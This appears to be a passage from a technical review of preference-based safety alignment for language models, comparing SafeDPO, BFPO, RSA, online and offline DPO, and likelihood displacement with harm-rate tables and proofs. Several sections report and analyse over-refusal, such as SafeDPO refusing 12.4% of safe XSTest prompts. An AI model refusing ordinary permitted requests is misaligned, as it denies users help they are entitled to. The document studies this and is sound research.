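A low average cost can also hide a very harmful answer. If 99 answers in 100 have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −4.75. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst cases. Here it is 0 over the worst 5% of answers and 20 over the worst 1%. The entropic risk measure includes every answer but weights high costs exponentially, and it gives 15.4 at a risk setting of 1. If the limit were −1, this model would meet it on average cost but exceed it under either risk measure.

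Zhang, Li and colleagues build such measures into a method called risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA), which trains in two steps with a loss similar to DPO's. The first step trains the reference model for helpfulness. The second trains the resulting model for safety and uses it as the new reference. The loss applies the risk measure at every token instead of once per response. In a variant, the developer averages the parameters of the helpful model and a very cautious one in proportions the developer chooses.

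However, the loss contains no severity scores, and the safety data record only which of two responses is less harmful. The risk measure uses differences in token probability between the helpful model and the model in training as a proxy for the cost. Experiments are needed to show whether this suppresses severe outputs in particular.

The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 pairs of responses for training and 3,000 for testing. Labels show which response in each pair is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether each is safe. DeepSeek-R1 scored the trained models' helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and their safety on 83 hostile ones. RSA balanced helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF and SACPO, an earlier two-step method without risk measures, and its safety scores varied less. The paper gives win rates and score distributions for this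 test but no harm rate. A test this small can also miss rare harmful outputs. If 1 in 100 responses is harmful, there is a 43% chance that a sample of 83 contains none.

In a second test, versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to recognize harm in multi-turn interactions. The CVaR version of RSA identified 81% of the harmful cases, up from 64% before training, and correctly recognized 49% of the harmless ones as harmless, up from 40%. The entropic version identified 91% of the harmful cases but only 31% of the harmless ones. These figures measure how well a model detects harm, which may differ from its tendency to cause it.

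### A hard constraint from reordered pairs

SafeDPO restores the constraint that Safe RLHF relaxed. Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leave all other rewards unchanged. The ideal model weights each response by the exponential of its reward, and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so it never gives an unsafe response.

The infinite penalty can't be used directly as a reward in training, but it means that a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, and DPO needs only preferences. SafeDPO therefore edits the helpfulness pairs before training. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them so that the safe response is preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It leaves all other pairs unchanged and then runs ordinary DPO, with no reward model, cost model or new sampling.

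Kim and colleagues also add a margin $\Delta$ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(z-\Delta)$, where $z$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. In plain DPO, a pair has little further effect once $z$ reaches 3, because its weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. With a margin of 10, the weight there is still above 0.99, so training keeps lowering the probability of the unsafe response. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

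The penalty does not have to be infinite to work in theory. Kim and colleagues' proof first subtracts a finite constant $C$ from the reward of each unsafe response and then lets $C$ grow. To keep the ideal harm rate below $\epsilon$, it is enough that

$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

where $\delta$ is the lowest probability with which the reference model answers any prompt safely. With beta at 0.1 and $\delta$ at only 1%, a penalty 1.4 points larger than the full range of rewards brings the ideal harm rate below one in 10,000. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that SafeDPO's margin follows directly from such a finite penalty. They also found that a very large $C$ in the loss makes training numerically unstable. Like SafeDPO, their method therefore swaps and drops pairs and keeps the constant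 moderate.

Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with beta at 0.1 and a margin of 10. Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score, scaled so that the model before alignment gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness preferences gets 10. A cost model judged the answers to the dataset's test prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers to XSTest.

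| Training | Helpfulness | Harm rate, dataset's test prompts | Harm rate, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 9.0 | 49.5% | 73.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 1.0 | 23.2% | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 2.8% | 0% | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs that reward unsafe answers was not nearly enough. SafeDPO instead reverses many of them, which trains the model to avoid the unsafe response. The margin also contributes: adding a margin of 10 to DPO on harmlessness preferences cut its harm rate on the dataset's test prompts from 23.2% to 6.1% and raised its helpfulness to 3.4. With the same margin, DPO on helpfulness preferences still had a harm rate of 48.4%, because many of the preferred responses in that data were unsafe.

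### Are unsafe answers really excluded?

The guarantee applies to an ideal model and depends on several assumptions.

- The labels are correct. An unsafe answer with a "safe" label keeps its finite reward and gains some of the probability that other unsafe answers lose. If the reference model answers harmfully 40% of the time and the labels miss 5% of those answers, the ideal harm rate is 3.2%. If the missed answers also earn 0.2 more reward than the safe ones for being more helpful, it is 20% at beta 0.1.
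- There are enough data. The proof deals with averages over the whole distribution of labelled pairs, and the dataset has 27,000 of them. In the first version of *SafeDPO*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) warned that reordering alone may require many samples. Dropping pairs with two unsafe responses can also remove exactly those prompts for which the model most needs a safe example. The first version kept these pairs, but a choice between two unsafe answers does not teach a model to give a safe one.
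- Optimization is exact. A standard language model, however, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues made three passes through the data. Training for longer is not an obvious remedy, because safety training with DPO tends to overfit severely, according to *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).
- The reference model gives a safe answer to every prompt with at least some minimum probability. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since a model can always refuse.

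In practice, some unsafe answers remain. On the dataset's test prompts, SafeDPO's harm rate was 0% as judged by GPT-4 and 2.8% as measured by the cost model. Human raters, who saw two answers to each of 100 prompts, put it at 5.7%, equivalent to about 11 answers in 200. In the same test, Safe RLHF's rate was 6.8%, a difference of about two answers. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the harm rate measured by the cost model ranged from 2.1% to 4.5% and did not fall steadily as model size increased.

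In human ratings, the harm rate fell from 57% before alignment to 5.7% after it. If all prompts were alike, an ideal model at beta 0.1 would show roughly the same fall with a reward gap of 0.31. The infinite penalty therefore had about the same measured effect as a small finite reward gap, and making the penalty stronger in the objective would not help. The remaining harm must come from the labels, the data, the training or mistakes by the judge.

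### Finite targets for safety and helpfulness

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) uses the same kind of labels without any infinite penalty. Zhang and colleagues assign each pair a number based on the safety of its two responses:

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\, s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_2 - \alpha$$

Here $s_1$ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 otherwise, $s_2$ is the same for the less helpful response, and $\alpha$ is a constant, set to 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between $g/\beta$ and the gap between the two log-ratios, which is the more helpful response's log-ratio minus the less helpful one's. Training therefore pushes this gap toward a specific value, as in IPO. Because $\beta$ was 0.01, the target values are very large.

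| More helpful response | Less helpful response | $g$ | Target gap in BFPO | Treatment in SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 | +100 | kept, with margin |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | +50 | kept |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 | dropped |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | −100 | swapped, with margin |

A target of −100 means that the unsafe response should become $e^{100}$ times less likely relative to the safe one. An ideal model trained to this target would almost never produce the unsafe response. BFPO also learns from pairs of unsafe responses, where it lowers the probability of the more helpful, and therefore more harmful, response.

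Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. They used a classifier to judge the model's answers to prompts from three sets designed to draw out harmful content, and AlpacaEval 2 to measure helpfulness.

| Training | Harm rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 37.1% | 10.99 |
| DPO, safety data only | 3.1% | 4.34 |
| DPO, both | 60.3% | 14.71 |
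| IPO, both | 10.2% | 13.15 |
| BFPO, both | 4.8% | 13.33 |

Compared with DPO on the mixed data, BFPO cut the harm rate by more than 90% with little loss of helpfulness. Much of that improvement may come from the squared loss, since IPO also uses one and had a harm rate of 10.2% without BFPO's safety-based targets. BFPO also normally draws equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each training step. In runs with $\alpha$ set to zero, switching to random mixing raised the harm rate from 7.1% to 11.2% and the AlpacaEval score from 12.76 to 15.59.

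Zhang and colleagues also gave Zephyr, the model in the first row of the table, a short extra stage of safety training. They sampled its answers to 9,000 harmful prompts and kept about 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Training on this set with BFPO reduced the harm rate from 37.1% to 11.2%, while DPO reduced it to 25.6%. Both methods increased helpfulness.

### The price in helpfulness

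On a dangerous request, helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Kim and colleagues told their human raters to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. In their example, a user wants to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, and raters were to count practical advice on hiding the abuse as helpful and suggestions for calming down as unhelpful. Under this rule, a model that stops answering such requests must score lower on helpfulness. Much of the fall from 86.8% to about 50% for both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is therefore intended. The dataset's own labels for the same example mark the calming answer as more helpful. A helpfulness score on dangerous prompts can therefore rise or fall as safety improves, depending on the instructions to raters.

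When a method sets a fixed weight on harm, raising that weight reduces harmful outputs but also makes the model less helpful. Kim and colleagues tested one such method, PeCAN, at several weights. At the highest weight, 3.2, its harm rate was 9.4% and its helpfulness score was 0.6. At the lowest, 0.15, its harm rate was 51.6% and its helpfulness score was 5.4. SafeDPO was nearly as helpful, scoring 4.9, with a harm rate of 2.8%, so a good result on one measure does not always require a poor result on the other.

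Harmless prompts are a better test of how much safety training makes a model less useful to ordinary users. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Beaver, which Dai and colleagues trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF, scored 1.00 on AlpacaEval 2 and BFPO scored 13.33, though the two started from different base models. On XSTest, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 3.2%. However, Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to 15.5% of the unsafe prompts, while SafeDPO gave none.

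SafeDPO's hard constraint bans unsafe responses but allows useful answers to harmless questions. An ideal SafeDPO model would explain how to kill an opponent in a video game, because that answer is safe and more helpful than a refusal. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's over-refusal to the constraint and call the trade-off structural. More likely, the model has learned to react to alarming words because its training dataset has too few harmless prompts that contain them.

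## Answers missing from the data, and what online sampling adds

A preference dataset usually contains two answers to each prompt, but a language model can give an enormous number of others. Offline training changes the probabilities of those other answers too, because all answers depend on the same parameters, but the loss does not measure those changes. Some of the harm that remains after offline alignment could therefore come from answers missing from the data. Online training generates and scores such answers, and in several experiments it left far fewer harmful outputs than offline training did, though missing answers explain only part of that difference.

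### Global and partial coverage

Response coverage describes how well the training data represent the answers the model may give. One way to measure it is to compare the trained model $\pi$ with $\mu$, the distribution that produced the training answers. If $\mu$ produces an answer once in 1,000 samples and $\pi$ produces it 10% of the time, the ratio of $\pi$ to $\mu$ for that answer is 100. A mistake about that answer barely raises the average error on the training data, but it affects a tenth of the answers users see.

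Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this ratio to define two levels of coverage. Global coverage is a limit on the ratio that holds for every answer and every possible model:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{global}} \qquad \text{for every model } \pi$$

Partial coverage requires a limit, $C_{\text{partial}}$, only for models that stay within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reference model.

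Global coverage must hold for every model, including one that always gives the rarest answer, so $\mu$ must produce every answer with a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{global}}$. No text dataset comes close to meeting this requirement with a useful value of $C_{\text{global}}$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{450}$. Partial coverage excludes models far from the reference, so its limit can be much smaller.

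### The three-answer example

Xu and colleagues give a very small example of what can go wrong without global coverage. The reference model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. The data contain a single preference pair, which ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. If the trained model gives $y_1$ with probability $a$ and $y_2$ with probability $b$, the two reference probabilities cancel, and the DPO loss is

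$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The probability of $y_3$ does not appear in this formula. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b$ is zero, no matter how the model divides the remaining probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$.

| Model | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| PPO's solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
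| One of DPO's solutions | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

If $y_3$ is harmful, the model in the last row gives harmful answers 90% of the time despite a perfect loss. PPO cannot reach this solution, because its penalty is infinite for a model that gives an answer with a reference probability of zero. Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that every model PPO can reach, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, minimizes the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimizers.

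The proof concerns which models minimize the loss, but whether training ends at a bad one depends on where it starts and how the answers share parameters. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where the data compared only some of the answers to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of the missing answers too highly, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

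PPO's protection is weaker in a real language model because the model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. When beta is low, a rare answer that the reward model scores too highly can still dominate, as in the earlier example of misjudged harmful answers.

### What a penalty on the model's own answers adds

In the three-answer example, the preference in the only pair is certain, and DPO's implicit reward for $y_3$ can be wrong by any amount. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail under milder conditions, even when its implicit rewards are almost right for every answer the reference model gives.

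If the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the same three-answer example are both too low by $\delta$, the DPO loss does not change, because it depends only on the difference between them. But each of these two answers then has only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its ideal probability, and $y_3$ gets the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of $\delta = 0.01$ moves about 10% of their probability to $y_3$, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%.

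This argument leads to a pair of theorems. Write $J$ for the usual objective, the average reward minus the penalty, and $\pi^*$ for the ideal model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error, on answers from the reference model, of DPO's implicit reward or of the online method's reward model. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) \lesssim C_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

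Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, because some models with accurate implicit rewards have an objective value of minus infinity. Online training needs only partial coverage, even though its reward model is trained on the same preference pairs, with no extra human labels. It needs less coverage because the reward model's scores have a fixed range and the penalty applies to the answers the model currently gives. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the trained model's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 20.

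That limit is still loose, because a model with a divergence of 20 could always give an answer that the reference model gives once in 485 million samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{partial}}$ can grow exponentially with the allowed divergence. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect online training to work better than offline training, but they do not predict how often a model trained either way will give harmful answers.

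The theory also suggests an improvement, Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It runs DPO on the fixed pairs and, at each step, samples some answers from the current model to compute the penalty, without anyone having to score them. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69. PPO still did better than HyPO on this task. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model had a length-corrected win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. None of these tests measured whether the models' answers were harmful.

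### How similar answers can fill the gaps

Neither DPO nor a reward model learns about each answer separately. Song and colleagues argue that this often helps DPO handle answers missing from the data, because what the model learns about the answers in the data carries over to similar ones.

The paper illustrates this with three answers described by two features. The first feature is 1, ½ and 0 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the second is 0, ½ and 1. The data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. As printed, the reward is 10 times the first feature, plus the second, which makes $y_1$ the best answer and contradicts the paper's conclusion. Swapping the two weights fixes the example and gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

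A model that scores answers by these features learns from comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ that moving half a step from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 points. It therefore gives $y_3$ a high score, even though $y_3$ was not in the comparisons. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and beta is 1, the ideal model gives $y_3$ 98.9% of the time and $y_2$ only 1.1%. The probability of $y_2$ falls even though it was normally the chosen answer. This likelihood displacement is harmless because the probability moves to a better answer. In safety training, $y_1$ might be complete instructions for a crime, $y_2$ incomplete instructions and $y_3$ a refusal.

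A simulation with 100 answers and 16 features gave the same result. The pairs covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one, but both DPO and online training made it more likely. Song and colleagues then ran a version with 500 answers and no shared features, so that learning about one answer gave no information about the others. There, DPO raised the average probability of the answers missing from the data, regardless of how good they were.

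Real language models are much closer to the case with shared features. Refusals are also similar across many topics, so a model should generalize them more easily than most kinds of answer. Finding out how far this works for a particular model requires measuring its harm rates.

### Harm rates on Llama-2-7B

The most detailed comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on the public dataset from Safe RLHF. When both answers in a pair were safe, they marked the more helpful one as chosen, and otherwise they marked the less harmful one. DPO and PPO both used a beta of 0.1.

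The dataset's official cost model classified each answer as harmful or not, and its official reward model scored helpfulness. Helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, the released Safe RLHF model.

| Training | Harm rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 58.4% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 44.6% | −4.19 |
| DPO with a better-matched reference model | 28.2% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 19.2% | +2.46 |
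| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 4.2% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 13.3% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 0.3% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 0.1% | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 0.1% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 0.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO with a better-matched reference model | 0.4% | +4.47 |

Plain DPO removed less than a quarter of the harmful answers and made the model less helpful. Xu and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the reference model, which was trained on Alpaca, and the answers in the preference data. They fine-tuned the reference model on the dataset's safe answers and ran DPO again, which cut the harm rate from 44.6% to 28.2%. The same change barely affected PPO's harm rate. Some of DPO's improvement probably came from the additional safe examples rather than from a better match. The paper also reports a harm rate of 47.9% for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B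 before alignment. If this is the better-matched reference model, its harm rate was already about 10 points lower than the first one's before DPO.

The effect of the two filters is harder to explain by coverage. They only remove answers, many of them, so coverage can only get worse, but the harm rate falls from 28.2% to 4.2%. The content of the remaining pairs is a better explanation. Pairs of two unsafe answers do not teach the model to give a safe one, and pairs of two safe answers train it to be more helpful, which can conflict with safety. After both filters, every pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one. Removing the pairs of safe answers also lowers helpfulness by more than five points.

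The same filters had the opposite effect on PPO. Its harm rate rose from 0.5% to 7.4% without the pairs of unsafe answers, and to 5.1% without either kind of pair. Its helpfulness rose to 5.88 in the first case and fell to −8.04 in the second, with the over-refusal described earlier. This may be because PPO's reward model has to score all sorts of answers during training, including bad ones, and pairs of unsafe answers help it learn which are worse.

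For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues replaced the dataset's answers with new ones sampled from the better-matched reference model, ranked them with a learned reward model, and trained on the resulting pairs. After each round, the latest model became the new reference model and generated the next set of answers. The first round, which still counts as offline alignment, reduced the harm rate to 13.3%, compared with 28.2% for DPO on the dataset's own answers. The labels changed along with the answers, so either change could have helped. The second round, which used answers from the improved model, reduced the rate to 0.3%.

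Iterative DPO matched PPO on harm but was far less helpful. Its helpfulness score was −2.96 after four rounds, compared with 1.69 for PPO. The ranking on harm also varies with the model. On the original Llama 7B, the harm rate was 6.9% for DPO, 0.0% for iterative DPO and 1.4% for PPO.

Neither judge was used in training, but PPO and iterative DPO were trained with a reward model built on the same dataset as the judges, so they could share the judges' mistakes. The cost model also makes mistakes, so a difference between 0.1% and 0.5% means little. The difference between 44.6% and 0.5% is much too large to dismiss as judge error, although PPO also made five passes through its training prompts and DPO made only two.

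### Very low rates from a fixed dataset

Offline training can also reach rates as low as PPO's. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Falcon 11B on 47,077 pairs from a later version of the same dataset, with the safer answer in each pair as the chosen one. They compared eleven offline losses and generated no new answers during training.

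The test used about 14,000 prompts on crime, hate speech, drugs, sexual content, self-harm and weapons, and another 31,000 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. The table also gives accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Training | Harm rate | Harm rate, adversarial prompts | IFEval | Mathematics |
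|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 35.6% | 45.6% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Noise contrastive alignment | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.1% | 1.5% |
| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization | 1.3% | 1.1% | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 0.7% | 1.0% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Robust DPO, which allows for wrong labels | 0.14% | 0.06% | 38.7% | 0.2% |
| IPO | 0.13% | 0.07% | 27.4% | 0.5% |

Ordinary DPO removed about 98% of the harmful answers, and even its worst category, weapons, had a harm rate of only 1.6%. But ORPO, a different loss that uses no reference model, left the harm rate at 33.7%.

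Alami and colleagues are inconsistent about whether alignment reduced the model's general abilities. In the abstract they warn of a loss, particularly in mathematics, but in discussing the results they describe the scores as on par with the original model's. The mathematics result is weak evidence of a loss, since the original model solved only 1.2% of the problems. IPO's drop of 11 points on IFEval is more serious. The other four benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. On three of them, scores changed by less than two points for every method in the table, and on the fourth by up to about three.

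The study's main weakness is that Alami and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which multiple-choice benchmarks would not reveal. They also did not train an online model for comparison, so their results cannot show whether online sampling would have made the model equally safe but more helpful.

The preference rule is a likely reason DPO worked so much better on Falcon than on Llama-2-7B. Alami and colleagues always chose the safer answer, whereas Xu and colleagues at first included pairs that rewarded helpfulness. After Xu and colleagues filtered their data to keep only pairs contrasting safe and unsafe answers, their DPO model's harm rate was 4.2%. Falcon was also safer to begin with, and the studies used different prompts and judges. The two studies suggest that a fixed dataset that consistently favors safe answers is enough to suppress most harmful answers to direct requests, even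 though it contains almost none of the answers the model could give.

### A direct test of the coverage explanation

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether online training does better simply because it draws on a wider range of answers. They ran IPO online, saved every pair of answers it generated, shuffled the pairs, and then ran IPO offline on them. The offline model therefore learned from the same answers and labels as the online model, but in a different order.

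The offline model barely improved on three of four datasets and came close to the online model only on general chat. If coverage explained the gap, the offline model should have caught up. A small amount of shuffling did no damage, so the answers only need to come from roughly the current model.

Training offline on better answers did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs from the final online model, which wrote much better answers than the starting model, but offline training on those pairs produced a model only slightly better than the starting model. Answers similar to those the starting model would write were more useful, which fits the improvement in Xu and colleagues' first round of iterative DPO.

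These findings do not contradict the theorems, in which online training helps because it penalizes the answers that the model currently gives. A shuffled dataset may contain the right correction but present it when the model rarely gives the answer being corrected. By the time the model gives that answer often, training may already have moved past the correction.

The experiment also shows a problem with judging safety from the training loss: a model can become good at recognizing preferred answers without becoming more likely to write them. The offline models learned to pick the better answer in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online models stayed near 50% but wrote better answers.

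One of the four datasets was Anthropic's harmlessness data, which makes this study more relevant to safety than most. Online training also reached a higher peak on that dataset, but its lead was smaller than on summarization or helpfulness. The study measured win rate against a fixed model, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as judge, so it does not show what share of answers were harmful. The trained models had only 770 million parameters.

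### Refreshing the answers more often

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for ways to get the benefit of online training with fewer resources, but most measured only general quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested semi-online DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and it nearly matched fully online DPO, as it had on AlpacaEval and mathematics. The model scored 32.0 before training, 39.4 with offline DPO, 61.1 with an update every ten steps and 62.8 with fully online DPO. The training prompts came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and a general reward model ranked the answers. The experiments did not measure harm, so it is unknown whether occasional updates would also bring most of the safety benefit.

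Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why a few rounds of DPO can be enough when each round uses fresh answers. Each round brings the model closer to the ideal one, which makes its next answers more informative. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the ideal one, and let $R$ be an upper limit on the distance between the two models' parameters. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal model, any method that learns only from the starting model's answers may need about $C/\varepsilon^2$ preference pairs. DPO with fresh answers in each round needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger.

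In bad cases, $C$ grows as fast as $e^R$, so it is about 22,000 when $R$ is 10. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the offline method then needs about 220 million pairs and the iterative one about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and that the labels follow the true preferences. If the labels were biased, the model would converge on the biased preferences.

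Both methods also need roughly $C$ pairs before they can learn much. This matters for prompts that the starting model almost always answers harmfully. If it gives a safe answer once in 10,000 attempts, neither offline nor online sampling from that model will supply many safe examples, so the developer has to get them elsewhere. Kim and colleagues propose mixing the model's own answers with others chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the starting model's coverage is.

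Fresh answers helped less in their experiments than in those of Lanchantin and colleagues. With a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training, 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4% after three rounds with fresh answers. On summarization, offline DPO got worse after its first pass through the data, while the iterative version kept improving for five rounds. These tests did not measure harm either.

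### Re-ranking fixed answers

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured safety in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. Their method keeps a fixed set of answers but revises the preferences between them during training. It rests on the hypothesis that DPO changes how a model ranks its likely answers much more than it changes which answers are likely. If so, updating the ranking could replace most of the sampling of new answers.

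Before training, the method samples several answers to each prompt from the starting model. A small reward model then picks out the pairs. It consists of one linear classifier for each layer of the language model, and it estimates safety from the model's internal state at the end of an answer. During training, it scores both answers again and computes a confidence $\gamma$ that the recorded order is right:

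$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\alpha R(y_w) - \alpha R(y_l)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the safety score, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores affect the confidence. The loss is $\gamma$ times the DPO loss for the recorded order plus $1-\gamma$ times the DPO loss for the reverse order. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, training on the pair stops when the model's implicit rewards imply a 90% preference for the chosen answer. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.3, training pushes the model towards the answer originally marked as rejected.

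The rates below are averages over three sets of prompts and two judge models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge. Iterative DPO sampled new answers for each pass through the data and ranked them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Model | Before alignment | DPO | Re-ranking | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.4% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
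| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

Re-ranking closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The paper reports an average of 5.9% for Qwen with re-ranking, but the six individual rates average 7.2%. Two of those six are identical to the rates for plain DPO, which may be a copying error. For the 7-billion-parameter models, re-ranking used about 2.1 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and iterative DPO used 688 times as much.

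Much of the benefit seems to come from the source of the answers. The DPO models in the table learned from the public dataset's answers, while re-ranking used the model's own. When Deng and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on Llama-2-7B with pairs selected by their small reward model, the harm rate fell from 25.7% to 22.8%. Adjusting the preferences during training lowered it further, to 21.4%. Re-ranking cannot add a safe answer if the original samples contain none. It also slightly reduced general knowledge, with accuracy on the MMLU benchmark falling from 45.9% to 43.5%.

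The gap between re-ranking and iterative DPO depends heavily on the judge. For Llama-2-7B, the average harm rates according to Llama Guard 2 were 24.3% with DPO, 19.0% with re-ranking and 9.7% with iterative DPO. According to MD-Judge, they were 27.3%, 23.7% and 24.5%, which would make re-ranking slightly safer than iterative DPO.

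## Why training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

DPO training meant only to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often can make it refuse them less often. The usual cause is likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls while the preference loss improves. The three-answer example showed that the DPO loss allows this. It can also happen in ordinary training, especially when the two responses in a pair are very similar.

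### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can widen that gap while making both responses less likely. The probability they lose goes to other responses. For example, if a model has only three ways of answering a dangerous request and two of them form a preference pair, lowering the probability of both raises the probability of the third.

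| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal marked as chosen | 40% | 20% |
| Refusal marked as rejected | 40% | 2% |
| Harmful answer, not in the data | 20% | 78% |

The chosen refusal is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the harm rate has almost quadrupled.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the simplest case they could, with one prompt and one-word answers.

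### No, Never and Yes

Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After briefly fine-tuning the model on one-word answers, Razin and colleagues ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of words.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
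| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, other spellings of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yeah, yes, other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of Yes |

When the two words had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite of the chosen word.

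The worst shifts did not always last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained an average of 40 percentage points in the first five steps, but by step 25 other spellings of "no" had gained the most. In Llama-3-8B, "No" and "Never" were each among the tokens that gained the most in only one of five runs, and only early in training. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but it does not show that the model stays there with longer training.

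### Why similar responses cause displacement

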